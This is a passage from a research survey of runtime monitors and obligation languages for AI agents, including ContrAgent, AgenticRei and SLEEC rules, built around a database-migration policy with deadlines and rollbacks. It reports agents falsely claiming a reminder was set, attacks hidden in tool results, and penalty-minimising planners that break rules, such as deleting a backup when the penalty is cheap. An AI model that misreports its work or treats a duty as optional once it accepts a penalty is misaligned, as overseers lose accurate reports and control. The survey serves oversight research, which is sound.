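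Finding missed duties afterwards is also difficult without explicit rules. Feng and colleagues gave 14 models the logs of coding agents and asked which safety steps were still outstanding. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of them. Five of the models found 42.82% on average when the log contained at most four actions after the earliest duty began, and 25.48% when it contained more than 16. A component that registers each duty as it arises does not lose track of it as the log grows, but it covers only the duties that someone has written down.

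### "Next action" and "eventually"

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses duties as formulas of linear temporal logic on finite traces. Each contract in its system, ContrAgent, has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails, ContrAgent does not treat the agent as violating the contract.

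The trace has one position for each action of the agent. ContrAgent adds the result of a tool call to the record of that call, so "next" means the agent's next action, not the tool's reply. With G for "always", X for "next" and F for "eventually", a duty to send a confirmation after a refund can take two forms:

- G(refund → X confirm)
- G(refund → F confirm)

The first is a punctual obligation. Once the refund has gone through, ContrAgent requires the agent to send the confirmation and rejects any other action. A rejected action does not enter the trace, so the agent can try again. If the session ends before the agent sends the confirmation, the agent has violated the contract.

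The second is an achievement obligation whose deadline is the end of the session. At that point, ContrAgent lists the pending duties and prompts the agent to perform them. Any that remain unperformed become violations.

The "next action" form gives ContrAgent the most control, but it is too strict for most duties. An agent that must report on a migration within an hour, for example, needs to do other things first. Two "next action" duties with the same trigger can also leave the agent with no permitted action. If a refund must be followed immediately by both a confirmation and an entry in the accounts, and these are separate actions, ContrAgent will reject whatever the agent does. The system's check for conflicting contracts could miss this because it only tests whether some session satisfies all the contracts, and a session without a refund does.

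The "eventually" form lets the agent choose when to act, but a session may last for days. The request at the end also helps only if the session ends normally, since a crashed agent cannot respond. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an earlier check for in-car assistants, which computes what an agent would still owe after its proposed actions.

### Duties to act and preconditions

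An agent can violate a duty to act by stopping, but it can't violate a precondition that way. For example, an agent that does nothing complies with a rule that requires approval before a refund, but an agent that issues a refund and then stops violates a rule that requires a confirmation afterward. Most published results for agent monitors concern preconditions.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks. In SOPBench, agents in seven areas of customer service must follow an operating procedure that permits some requests and forbids others. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the results were:

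| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent stopped nearly all forbidden tasks without making the agent refuse permitted ones. But the test covered only whether the agent may do what the customer asks, so the results are evidence about preconditions.

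In τ²-bench, customer service agents also have to follow written policies. Xiao and colleagues encoded the 37 rules that a program can check from the names, arguments and order of tool calls. In the three areas tested, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks correctly on all four attempts, but it broke a rule at least once on every one of those tasks. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a prohibition on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, it completed 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks without a violation on all four attempts. o4-mini commonly broke a precondition by acting before looking up the customer's data usage. These models are well behind those available at the end of 2026.

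The other two benchmarks test whether contracts can block attacks hidden in tool results and recognise risky behaviour in logs. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues demonstrate four more types of temporal rule, such as "at most two transfers" and "no refund before a policy check", but an agent that does nothing complies with all of them. They do not report how often agents perform a pending duty when ContrAgent reminds them. Their experiments therefore support using ContrAgent to enforce preconditions, but leave its treatment of duties to act largely untested.

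Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use the word "obligation" for preconditions. Their five "obligations" require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data outside or controls a device. The first is, in simplified notation:

- G(delete → earlier approved)

Kekatos and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs from benchmarks of attacks on agents. The rules detected 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of those in STAC, but they also reported violations in 29.3% of AgentDojo's harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so every deletion or payment counts as a violation. They acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same results.

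This problem lies more in the records than in the logic. Each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, who therefore cannot approve a later proposal. In τ-bench, where agents converse with users, 52.5% of runs contain an approval before the agent changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues could not have tested a 60-minute deadline on any of the three attack benchmarks they examined, because none records real times. They wrote their own logs to test timed rules, but those rules also look backwards. For example, one allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours.

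One proposal is that future logs record 12 fields for every event, including the time, the approval, and the state before and after the event. The times and states would also help in checking whether an agent has met its duties to act.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) similarly uses "obligation" to mean the evidence a system needs before it releases a high-risk action. A company comparing products should therefore check whether "support for obligations" covers anything the agent must do after it has acted.

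### Evidence that the agent has done its duty

If discharging an obligation depends on the agent, a monitor needs evidence beyond the agent's own statement that it has done so. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise a reminder for the next day although they cannot act after the conversation ends, and agents that report "Reminder set" when they have set none. The first problem could also affect AgenticRei's 15-day report, because the agent that made the payment may no longer be running when the report is due. The company therefore needs a way to restart that agent or give the duty to another.

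A proposed AgenticRei feature would use digitally signed credentials as proof that a duty was performed. The security officer's system would sign a statement that it had received the notice, and AgenticRei would store this statement next to the duty. The statement is better proof than the agent's log because it comes from the party that was supposed to receive the notice. A single query could then list every duty issued in a month with its deadline and proof of performance. The feature is still in development, and the prototype only simulates credential verification.

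Even a genuine record may not be enough to establish whether an agent complied. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must restore a secure connection setting and keep it in place until a deadline. In two runs, the agent applies the same repair, but in one a later rollback undoes it. A log that contains only the repair is identical for both runs, so no monitor could determine from it which run complied.

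Yu and colleagues count a duty as fulfilled only if an authorised agent responded after the duty arose and before the deadline, and the effect lasted as long as required. To find a violation, they need a log that covers every channel through which the agent could have responded. If they can establish neither, the verdict is "undetermined". For an achievement obligation such as sending a report, one reliable receipt can prove fulfilment, but a missing receipt proves a violation only if the log would have contained it.

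To measure the effect of missing evidence, they took 398 pairs of runs in which one run complied and the other did not. When they removed evidence such as whether a message arrived or a repair lasted, 82.4% of the pairs became indistinguishable. They chose that evidence because it was relevant, so the 82.4% figure does not measure how often ordinary logs lack it. In a separate set of 360 ordinary runs, human annotators found 43 violations and could not reach a verdict on 29 runs. Those 29 are a small share of all the runs, but a large number compared with the 43 violations.

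### Clauses 1 and 2 of the database example

Clause 1 requires the agent to keep a restorable backup from its first write until the result passes verification. In AgenticRei's examples, obligations are actions to perform, not conditions to maintain. A drafter could replace the clause with two access rules that allow the agent to write only if a backup exists and forbid it to delete the backup before verification. AgenticRei would then block the deletion at 14:30, which is better than reporting it afterwards. But if a faulty disk destroyed the backup, these rules would not detect the loss.

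ContrAgent can state the clause more directly, using W for "weak until":

- G(write → (backup W verified))

ContrAgent can read "backup" from a stored fact about the session, but another program has to test the backup and update that fact. If the drafter replaces "backup" with "no deletion", ContrAgent can check the rule from the tool calls alone, but the rule then has the same gap as AgenticRei's.

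This clause does not suit the account of Kalala and colleagues, under which a duty ends as soon as its condition becomes true. The agent could discharge the duty by making a backup, then delete the backup a minute later.

Clause 2 requires the agent to finish and report within 60 minutes of starting. In AgenticRei, the drafter can attach a reporting duty to the permission to start. The policy states what triggers the duty and what the agent must do, but the 60-minute limit is recorded only in a comment or in the ObligationManager's settings. Kalala and colleagues' logic can also make starting the migration an obligation-producing action, but the duty has no deadline.

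The formula G(start → F done) in ContrAgent gives the agent until the end of the session. ContrAgent's software also has a predicate for the time since an event, although its formal model leaves this out. With "in-time" for "at most 60 minutes since the start" and U for "until", the clause becomes:

- G(start → (in-time U (done ∧ in-time)))

A report at 14:50 satisfies this formula. If the agent is still copying tables at 15:01, the formula is false. The agent also violates it by ending the session at 14:20 without a report.

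However, ContrAgent evaluates the formula only when the agent acts. In the run where the log has no entry between 14:58 and 15:07, ContrAgent cannot report the missed deadline until 15:07. The action at 15:07 is the rollback, which ContrAgent would block by default because it comes after the deadline. To avoid this, the drafter would have to select one of ContrAgent's other responses, such as referring the action to a human.

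The metric temporal logic that Kekatos and colleagues use can state both clauses, even though their own rules contain no duties to act. Let ONCE[a,b] mean "at some point between a and b minutes ago", and let a clock add an event called "tick" to the log every minute. With m as the label of a migration, these patterns describe violations:

- clause 1: delete-backup(m) ∧ (¬verified(m) SINCE write(m))
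- clause 2: tick ∧ ONCE[61,61] start(m) ∧ ¬ONCE[1,61] done(m)

The first finds a deletion after a write with no verification in between. To cover other ways of losing the backup, the log would need to record regular checks of whether the backup still exists. The second finds a migration that started exactly 61 minutes ago, with no report in the 60 minutes after it started. Its verdicts match those of the earlier defeasible rules for clause 2. The label prevents a report on one migration from discharging the duty for another.

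Of these systems, this one states clause 2 most completely, because its formula includes the trigger, the required act and the deadline. It still depends on a clock outside the agent for the ticks.

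## Stating what an AI agent must do when it fails

Once a monitor finds that the agent missed its 15:00 deadline, clause 3 of the database policy requires a rollback by 15:10. Obligation languages express this requirement as a new obligation that the violation triggers, with its own deadline. Systems built for AI agents respond to a violation in several ways, only some of which create a new obligation.

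### Stopping the agent

The simplest response to a failure is to stop the agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each agent a contract that limits its time and resources, such as the number of tokens (units of text) its language model may process. If the agent exceeds a limit, an outside program halts it and records the breach for audit. An active contract ends in one of four final states (fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated), so a breach never creates a further duty.

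Ye and Tan chose this design because developers usually create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves nobody to sanction. They assign responsibility to the orchestrator, the program that gave the agent its budget.

The experiments mostly concern token use. On 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without a token limit. They solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without contracts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The outside program can count tokens only after each call to the model, so it stopped one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after the agent had used 56,000.

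Halting works well when the main risk is that the agent will carry on, as with two agents that sent each other requests for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Halting would be a poor response to a late migration, because an agent halted at 15:00 leaves the database half-migrated and cannot roll it back.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a contract with a deadline will begin settlement or termination by that deadline, whatever the agent does. A company could make the rollback part of termination, but the theorem does not limit how long termination takes, so the company would need a separate deadline for finishing the rollback.

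### Returning to compliance

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. Any violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. An agent may violate a soft constraint at step t if it satisfies the constraint again by step t + k, or by the last step of the session if that comes sooner. The drafter can list corrective actions for each soft constraint. If these fail a set number of times, the software moves to a stronger response, up to calling a human or ending the session.

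The agent therefore has to satisfy the same constraint again by a deadline. This is not a new obligation, and the corrective actions are only a means of meeting the original one. A rollback does not fit this pattern because it leaves the migration unfinished. The drafter would need a constraint that a rollback can restore, such as "customers have a working database". Hard constraints, whose breaches are the most serious, have no corrective actions, and in the experiments the software only logged their violations.

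Bhardwaj tested seven models as financial advisers in 1,980 sessions. After a soft violation, the software showed the model which constraints it had violated and let it try once more. In 12-turn sessions, the reported recovery rate was 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3.

These rates are hard to interpret because, in another test, Bhardwaj reports 100% recovery for contracts that had no recovery mechanism and no soft violations to recover from. The main comparison has a bigger problem. Agents with contracts averaged 6.15 soft violations in six turns, while agents without contracts averaged 0.10. The same evaluator checked both groups, so Bhardwaj's explanation that contracts make violations visible cannot account for the difference.

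*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to recovery for another reason. If a system relaxes its limits after a violation, an attacker can provoke violations to loosen them. This is a sound objection to relaxing limits automatically, but it does not apply to rollbacks or to asking the model to try again.

### Weighing penalties before acting

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) adds penalties to AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language. Each rule can carry penalty points, and a planning program adds up the points each possible plan would incur. The points only influence which plan the agent chooses beforehand, so the agent owes nothing further after a breach.

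The rules have no deadlines either. A duty to report would apply at every step where its condition held, and the agent would incur the penalty again at each of those steps without a report. To express clause 3, a drafter would have to add a condition such as "overdue" to the description of the world and write a separate rule that requires a rollback when that condition holds.

The main example is a self-driving car in a small street grid. In normal mode, the planner minimises penalties first and travel time second. On one route, it finds a plan with no penalty that takes 67 units of time, including a wait for a stopped school bus. In emergency mode, the planner reverses this order. The car then ignores a "Do not enter" sign and breaks every speed limit on the way. This plan incurs 15 penalty points but takes only 30 units of time.

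An agent should not commit some breaches even in an emergency. For these, Tummala and Inclezan set a very high penalty, such as 50 points, and exclude every plan that would incur it. In their tests, the car stopped for pedestrians even in emergency mode, whereas it drove on under a planner from an earlier framework that only minimized the number of steps.

### Computing the missing actions

The in-car system in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* tells the agent exactly what it still has to do. A language model first translates the written policy into rules that a program can run. Under one rule, an agent that switches on the air conditioning must close any window that is more than 20% open.

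Suppose the four windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, and the agent proposes only to switch on the air conditioning. The program works out the resulting state of the car and finds that two windows would break the rule. It returns the proposal with the two commands that would close them. Once the agent adds these commands, the program approves the proposal.

Here the duty arises from a proposed action, and the agent has to perform it in the same turn, so the check prevents a breach rather than prescribing what follows one. After a fixed number of revisions, the system makes one last request and then releases the proposal even if a fault remains, and no rule covers what the agent must do after that.

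CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, tested the system on 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the results were:

| Measure | In-car system | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks with at least one success in three | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks with three successes in three | 53.3% | 50.0% |

The difference on the last measure is one task. The system used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline and took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2. It includes 25 other checks, such as whether the agent asked for confirmation, so the scores do not show how much the computed actions contributed.

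A similar rule could return the rollback command once 60 minutes had passed, if a tool reported the time since the start. But the program, like ContrAgent, runs only when the agent proposes something.

### A fallback with its own time limit

The closest match to clauses 2 and 3 comes from robotics. SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) have the form "when trigger then response". The word "within" sets a time limit, "unless" introduces an exception and "otherwise" introduces a fallback. In an example from *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), a robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes, otherwise it must visit the patient within 5 minutes. The 5 minutes start when the 30 minutes run out. In the same style, the database clauses become:

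- when MigrationStarted then MigrationReported within 60 minutes otherwise DatabaseRestored within 10 minutes

The fallback is a new obligation with its own deadline. SLEEC also separates breaches from exceptions, as Prakken and Sergot wanted. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a care robot that must open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot must instead leave them closed and explain why. A robot that leaves them closed for this reason has not breached an obligation, but a robot that resorts to the late visit has.

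A second exception requires the robot to open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, the enforcement method in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives priority to the last exception listed, so the robot opens the curtains.

As in Symboleo, the notation does not show whether the second duty makes up for the failure, so reparations would need a separate label.

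Published tests of SLEEC tools have focused on the rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps lawyers, ethicists and engineers find faults in a set of rules. Researchers had already tried the tool's components in nine case studies. Finding faults can improve a policy before a robot uses it, but does not show that the robot will carry out a fallback in time.

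*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) adds a check on the agent itself, in which developers compare the rules with the agent's capabilities and add any capability that a trigger, exception or response needs. If they cannot find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, they conclude that a compliant agent is infeasible. In the database example, they would have to establish before the migration that the agent can restore a backup, preferably within ten minutes.

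### Agents that learn from violations

Neufeld and co-authors tested contrary-to-duty norms on agents that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the training program uses a theorem prover for defeasible rules to determine when to penalize the agent.

In the merchant game described earlier, a breach creates a new obligation to hand over the goods, but this obligation applies for as long as the attack lasts and has no clock-time deadline.

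The merchant's success after training with separate penalties is the best evidence among these systems that an agent can learn to do the right thing after a breach. But the game is small, and the designers knew every state and norm in advance. An agent that works on a company's database will meet failures that its training didn't cover.

### The database policy on three logs

The full policy combines the versions of the clauses that worked best:

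- Clause 1: from its first write, the agent must keep a restorable backup until the new database passes verification or a restored one passes a check.
- Clauses 2 and 3: start ⇒ O done ⊗ O restored, with 60 minutes for the first link and 10 more for the second.
- Clause 4: if the agent violates O restored, it must page the engineer within a minute, and still has to do so if it misses that deadline. It must also write nothing until the engineer takes over.
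- Clause 5: the engineer may extend the deadline or waive the report. In these logs, the engineer does neither.

In the first log, the migration succeeds:

| Time | Event | In force afterwards | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | the agent starts | finish and report by 15:00 | no violation |
| 14:05 | the agent makes a backup | finish and report by 15:00 | no violation |
| 14:06 | the agent first writes to the new database | finish and report by 15:00; keep the backup | no violation |
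| 14:50 | the agent reports the finished migration | keep the backup | no violation |
| 15:20 | a colleague verifies the result | none | fully compliant |

The second log is the same up to 14:06, but the agent runs late and rolls back:

| Time | Event | In force afterwards | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | the deadline passes while the agent is copying | restore by 15:10; keep the backup | one violation, not repaired |
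| 15:07 | the agent restores the old database | keep the backup | one violation, repaired |
| 15:12 | the restored database passes a check | none | weakly compliant |

In the third log, the rollback fails as well:

| Time | Event | In force afterwards | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | the deadline passes while the agent is copying | restore by 15:10; keep the backup | one violation, not repaired |
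| 15:04 | the agent begins a rollback | restore by 15:10; keep the backup | one violation, not repaired |
| 15:10 | the deadline passes during the rollback | page by 15:11; no writes; keep the backup | non-compliant, two violations |
| 15:11 | the deadline passes without a page | page, now overdue; no writes; keep the backup | non-compliant, three violations |
| 15:13 | the agent pages the engineer | no writes; keep the backup | non-compliant, three violations |
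| 15:25 | the engineer takes over | keep the backup | non-compliant, three violations |

The policy gives a definite answer at every step of all three logs. In the third log, the verdict cannot improve after 15:10, but the agent still has duties and a reason to perform them.

The third log also shows a weakness in the policy. At 15:10 the agent has to stop writing in the middle of a rollback, even if it needs only one more minute. Clause 5 lets the engineer extend "the deadline", which probably means the migration deadline. The company should let the engineer extend the rollback deadline too, or let the agent finish a rollback it has already begun.

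The third log would be treated more leniently under the kind of contract described in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which lists acceptable outcomes and is satisfied by any one of them. These outcomes can include handing the problem to a human. If the company listed a page to the engineer, the agent's page at 15:13 could count as success. So could a page at 14:01 from an agent that had not tried to migrate anything. This approach makes sense where the agent should hand over difficult cases, but it loses the order of preference that a reparation chain records.

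### An effect that nobody can undo

Suppose the new system emails each customer as their record arrives, and some emails contain another customer's address. The agent misses its deadline and restores the old database at 15:07. The run is weakly compliant under the policy, even though the emails are still in customers' inboxes.

The main gap here is that an agent can't undo some violations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes rollback among six ways for a control system to intervene, but no control system can recall an email that someone has read. The language can still describe this case correctly. A drafter can forbid messages to customers before verification and provide no reparation, so that a run that breaks the rule is non-compliant whatever the agent does next. A separate rule can still give the agent something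 useful to do by requiring it to tell the engineer which customers received a wrong email.

The language in Bhardwaj's framework also has a gap. The drafter cannot attach corrective actions to hard constraints, and a ban on such emails would naturally be a hard constraint.

When an action would have a permanent effect, the better protection is to block it until someone approves it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* points out that a human can reverse a wrongly blocked operation but not a leak.

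### A session that ends with a duty pending

Suppose the agent's session ends at 15:05, but the rollback is due at 15:10. Some systems give a definite verdict as soon as the session ends. ContrAgent counts a pending duty as violated, and Bhardwaj's definition cuts the recovery period short. Customers still need their database restored after either verdict.

The database policy handles this better because its deadlines depend on the clock, not the session. At 15:05 the rollback is still due in five minutes. The problem is again the agent's ability to act, since the agent that owes the rollback is no longer running. The company could partly fix this by making the orchestrator, which will still exist, responsible for the rollback and letting it assign the work to an agent. AgenticRei's escalation would help only after the deadline had passed.

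Handing the rollback to a second agent may not be safe if both agents use the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Pairing different models made joint failure significantly less likely. The agents worked on the same mission in turn and did not take over after a crash, so the figure may not apply exactly to rollbacks. A short script that restores the backup without a language model seems a better choice.

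### Two migrations and one rollback

Suppose the agent migrates the customer database and the order database at the same time and misses both deadlines. At 15:07 the log records one rollback. Under the policy as written, that single rollback satisfies both duties.

A language with variables can avoid this, as with the repeated collections of personal information. With m for a migration, clauses 2 and 3 become:

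- start(m) ⇒ O done(m) ⊗ O restored(m)

Rolling back the customer database then leaves the duty for the order database in force. AOPL rules can also contain variables, so a planner can penalize each breach separately.

Even with labels, Bhardwaj's probabilistic definition can count an agent as recovered while a violation remains, because it measures the share of soft constraints that the agent satisfies. Suppose there are ten soft constraints, the drafter tolerates a shortfall of 10%, and two constraints are violated because two databases are down. The score is 80%, so the agent has to recover. One rollback raises the score to 90%, which counts as recovery although the second database is still down.

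A language with variables can specify which of two databases the agent must restore, but a log entry that contains only "rollback complete" does not show which one it restored. The agent might have restored both, if they share a server and it reset the whole machine. The log should therefore include a check of each database after the rollback.

### An agent that breaches because the penalty is cheap

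Suppose the agent is running out of disk space and can finish the migration by 15:00 only if it deletes the backup. The company assigns 2 penalty points to deleting the backup and 3 to a late migration, so a planner that minimises penalties will delete the backup. The database policy ranks the late migration as the better option, because only the late migration has a reparation.

The agent can keep the backup, and the log shows that it did not. The gap is in the penalty language, which reduces every breach to a number and so lets an agent treat a duty as optional if it accepts the penalty. Critics feared that ⊗ chains would have the same effect. Even AOPL's "strict" rules work this way. Merhout and Inclezan (2026) explain in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* that breaking a strict rule incurs a penalty but does not rule out the plan.

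One solution is to keep the most important norms out of the calculation. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) treats a norm as a constraint on how an agent may behave and maximises the reward only among the behaviours that satisfy it. With clause 1 as a constraint, no saving in time could justify deleting the backup. But a constraint is of little use when every available option breaks it, because the agent still needs a way to choose the least bad one.

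In that situation, the penalties should rise with the seriousness of the breach. In Tummala and Inclezan's emergency plan, the car drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Their model treats all speeds above 55 alike, so driving at 65 would have taken the same time. It would also have drawn the same 3-point penalty, the maximum for speeding, so the planner had no reason to choose the lower speed. Merhout and Inclezan avoid this problem in a program that schedules hospital nurses. The penalty for an understaffed shift is 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, so a shift with one nurse instead of three gets 7. For the migration, the company could add points for each minute that customers have no working database.
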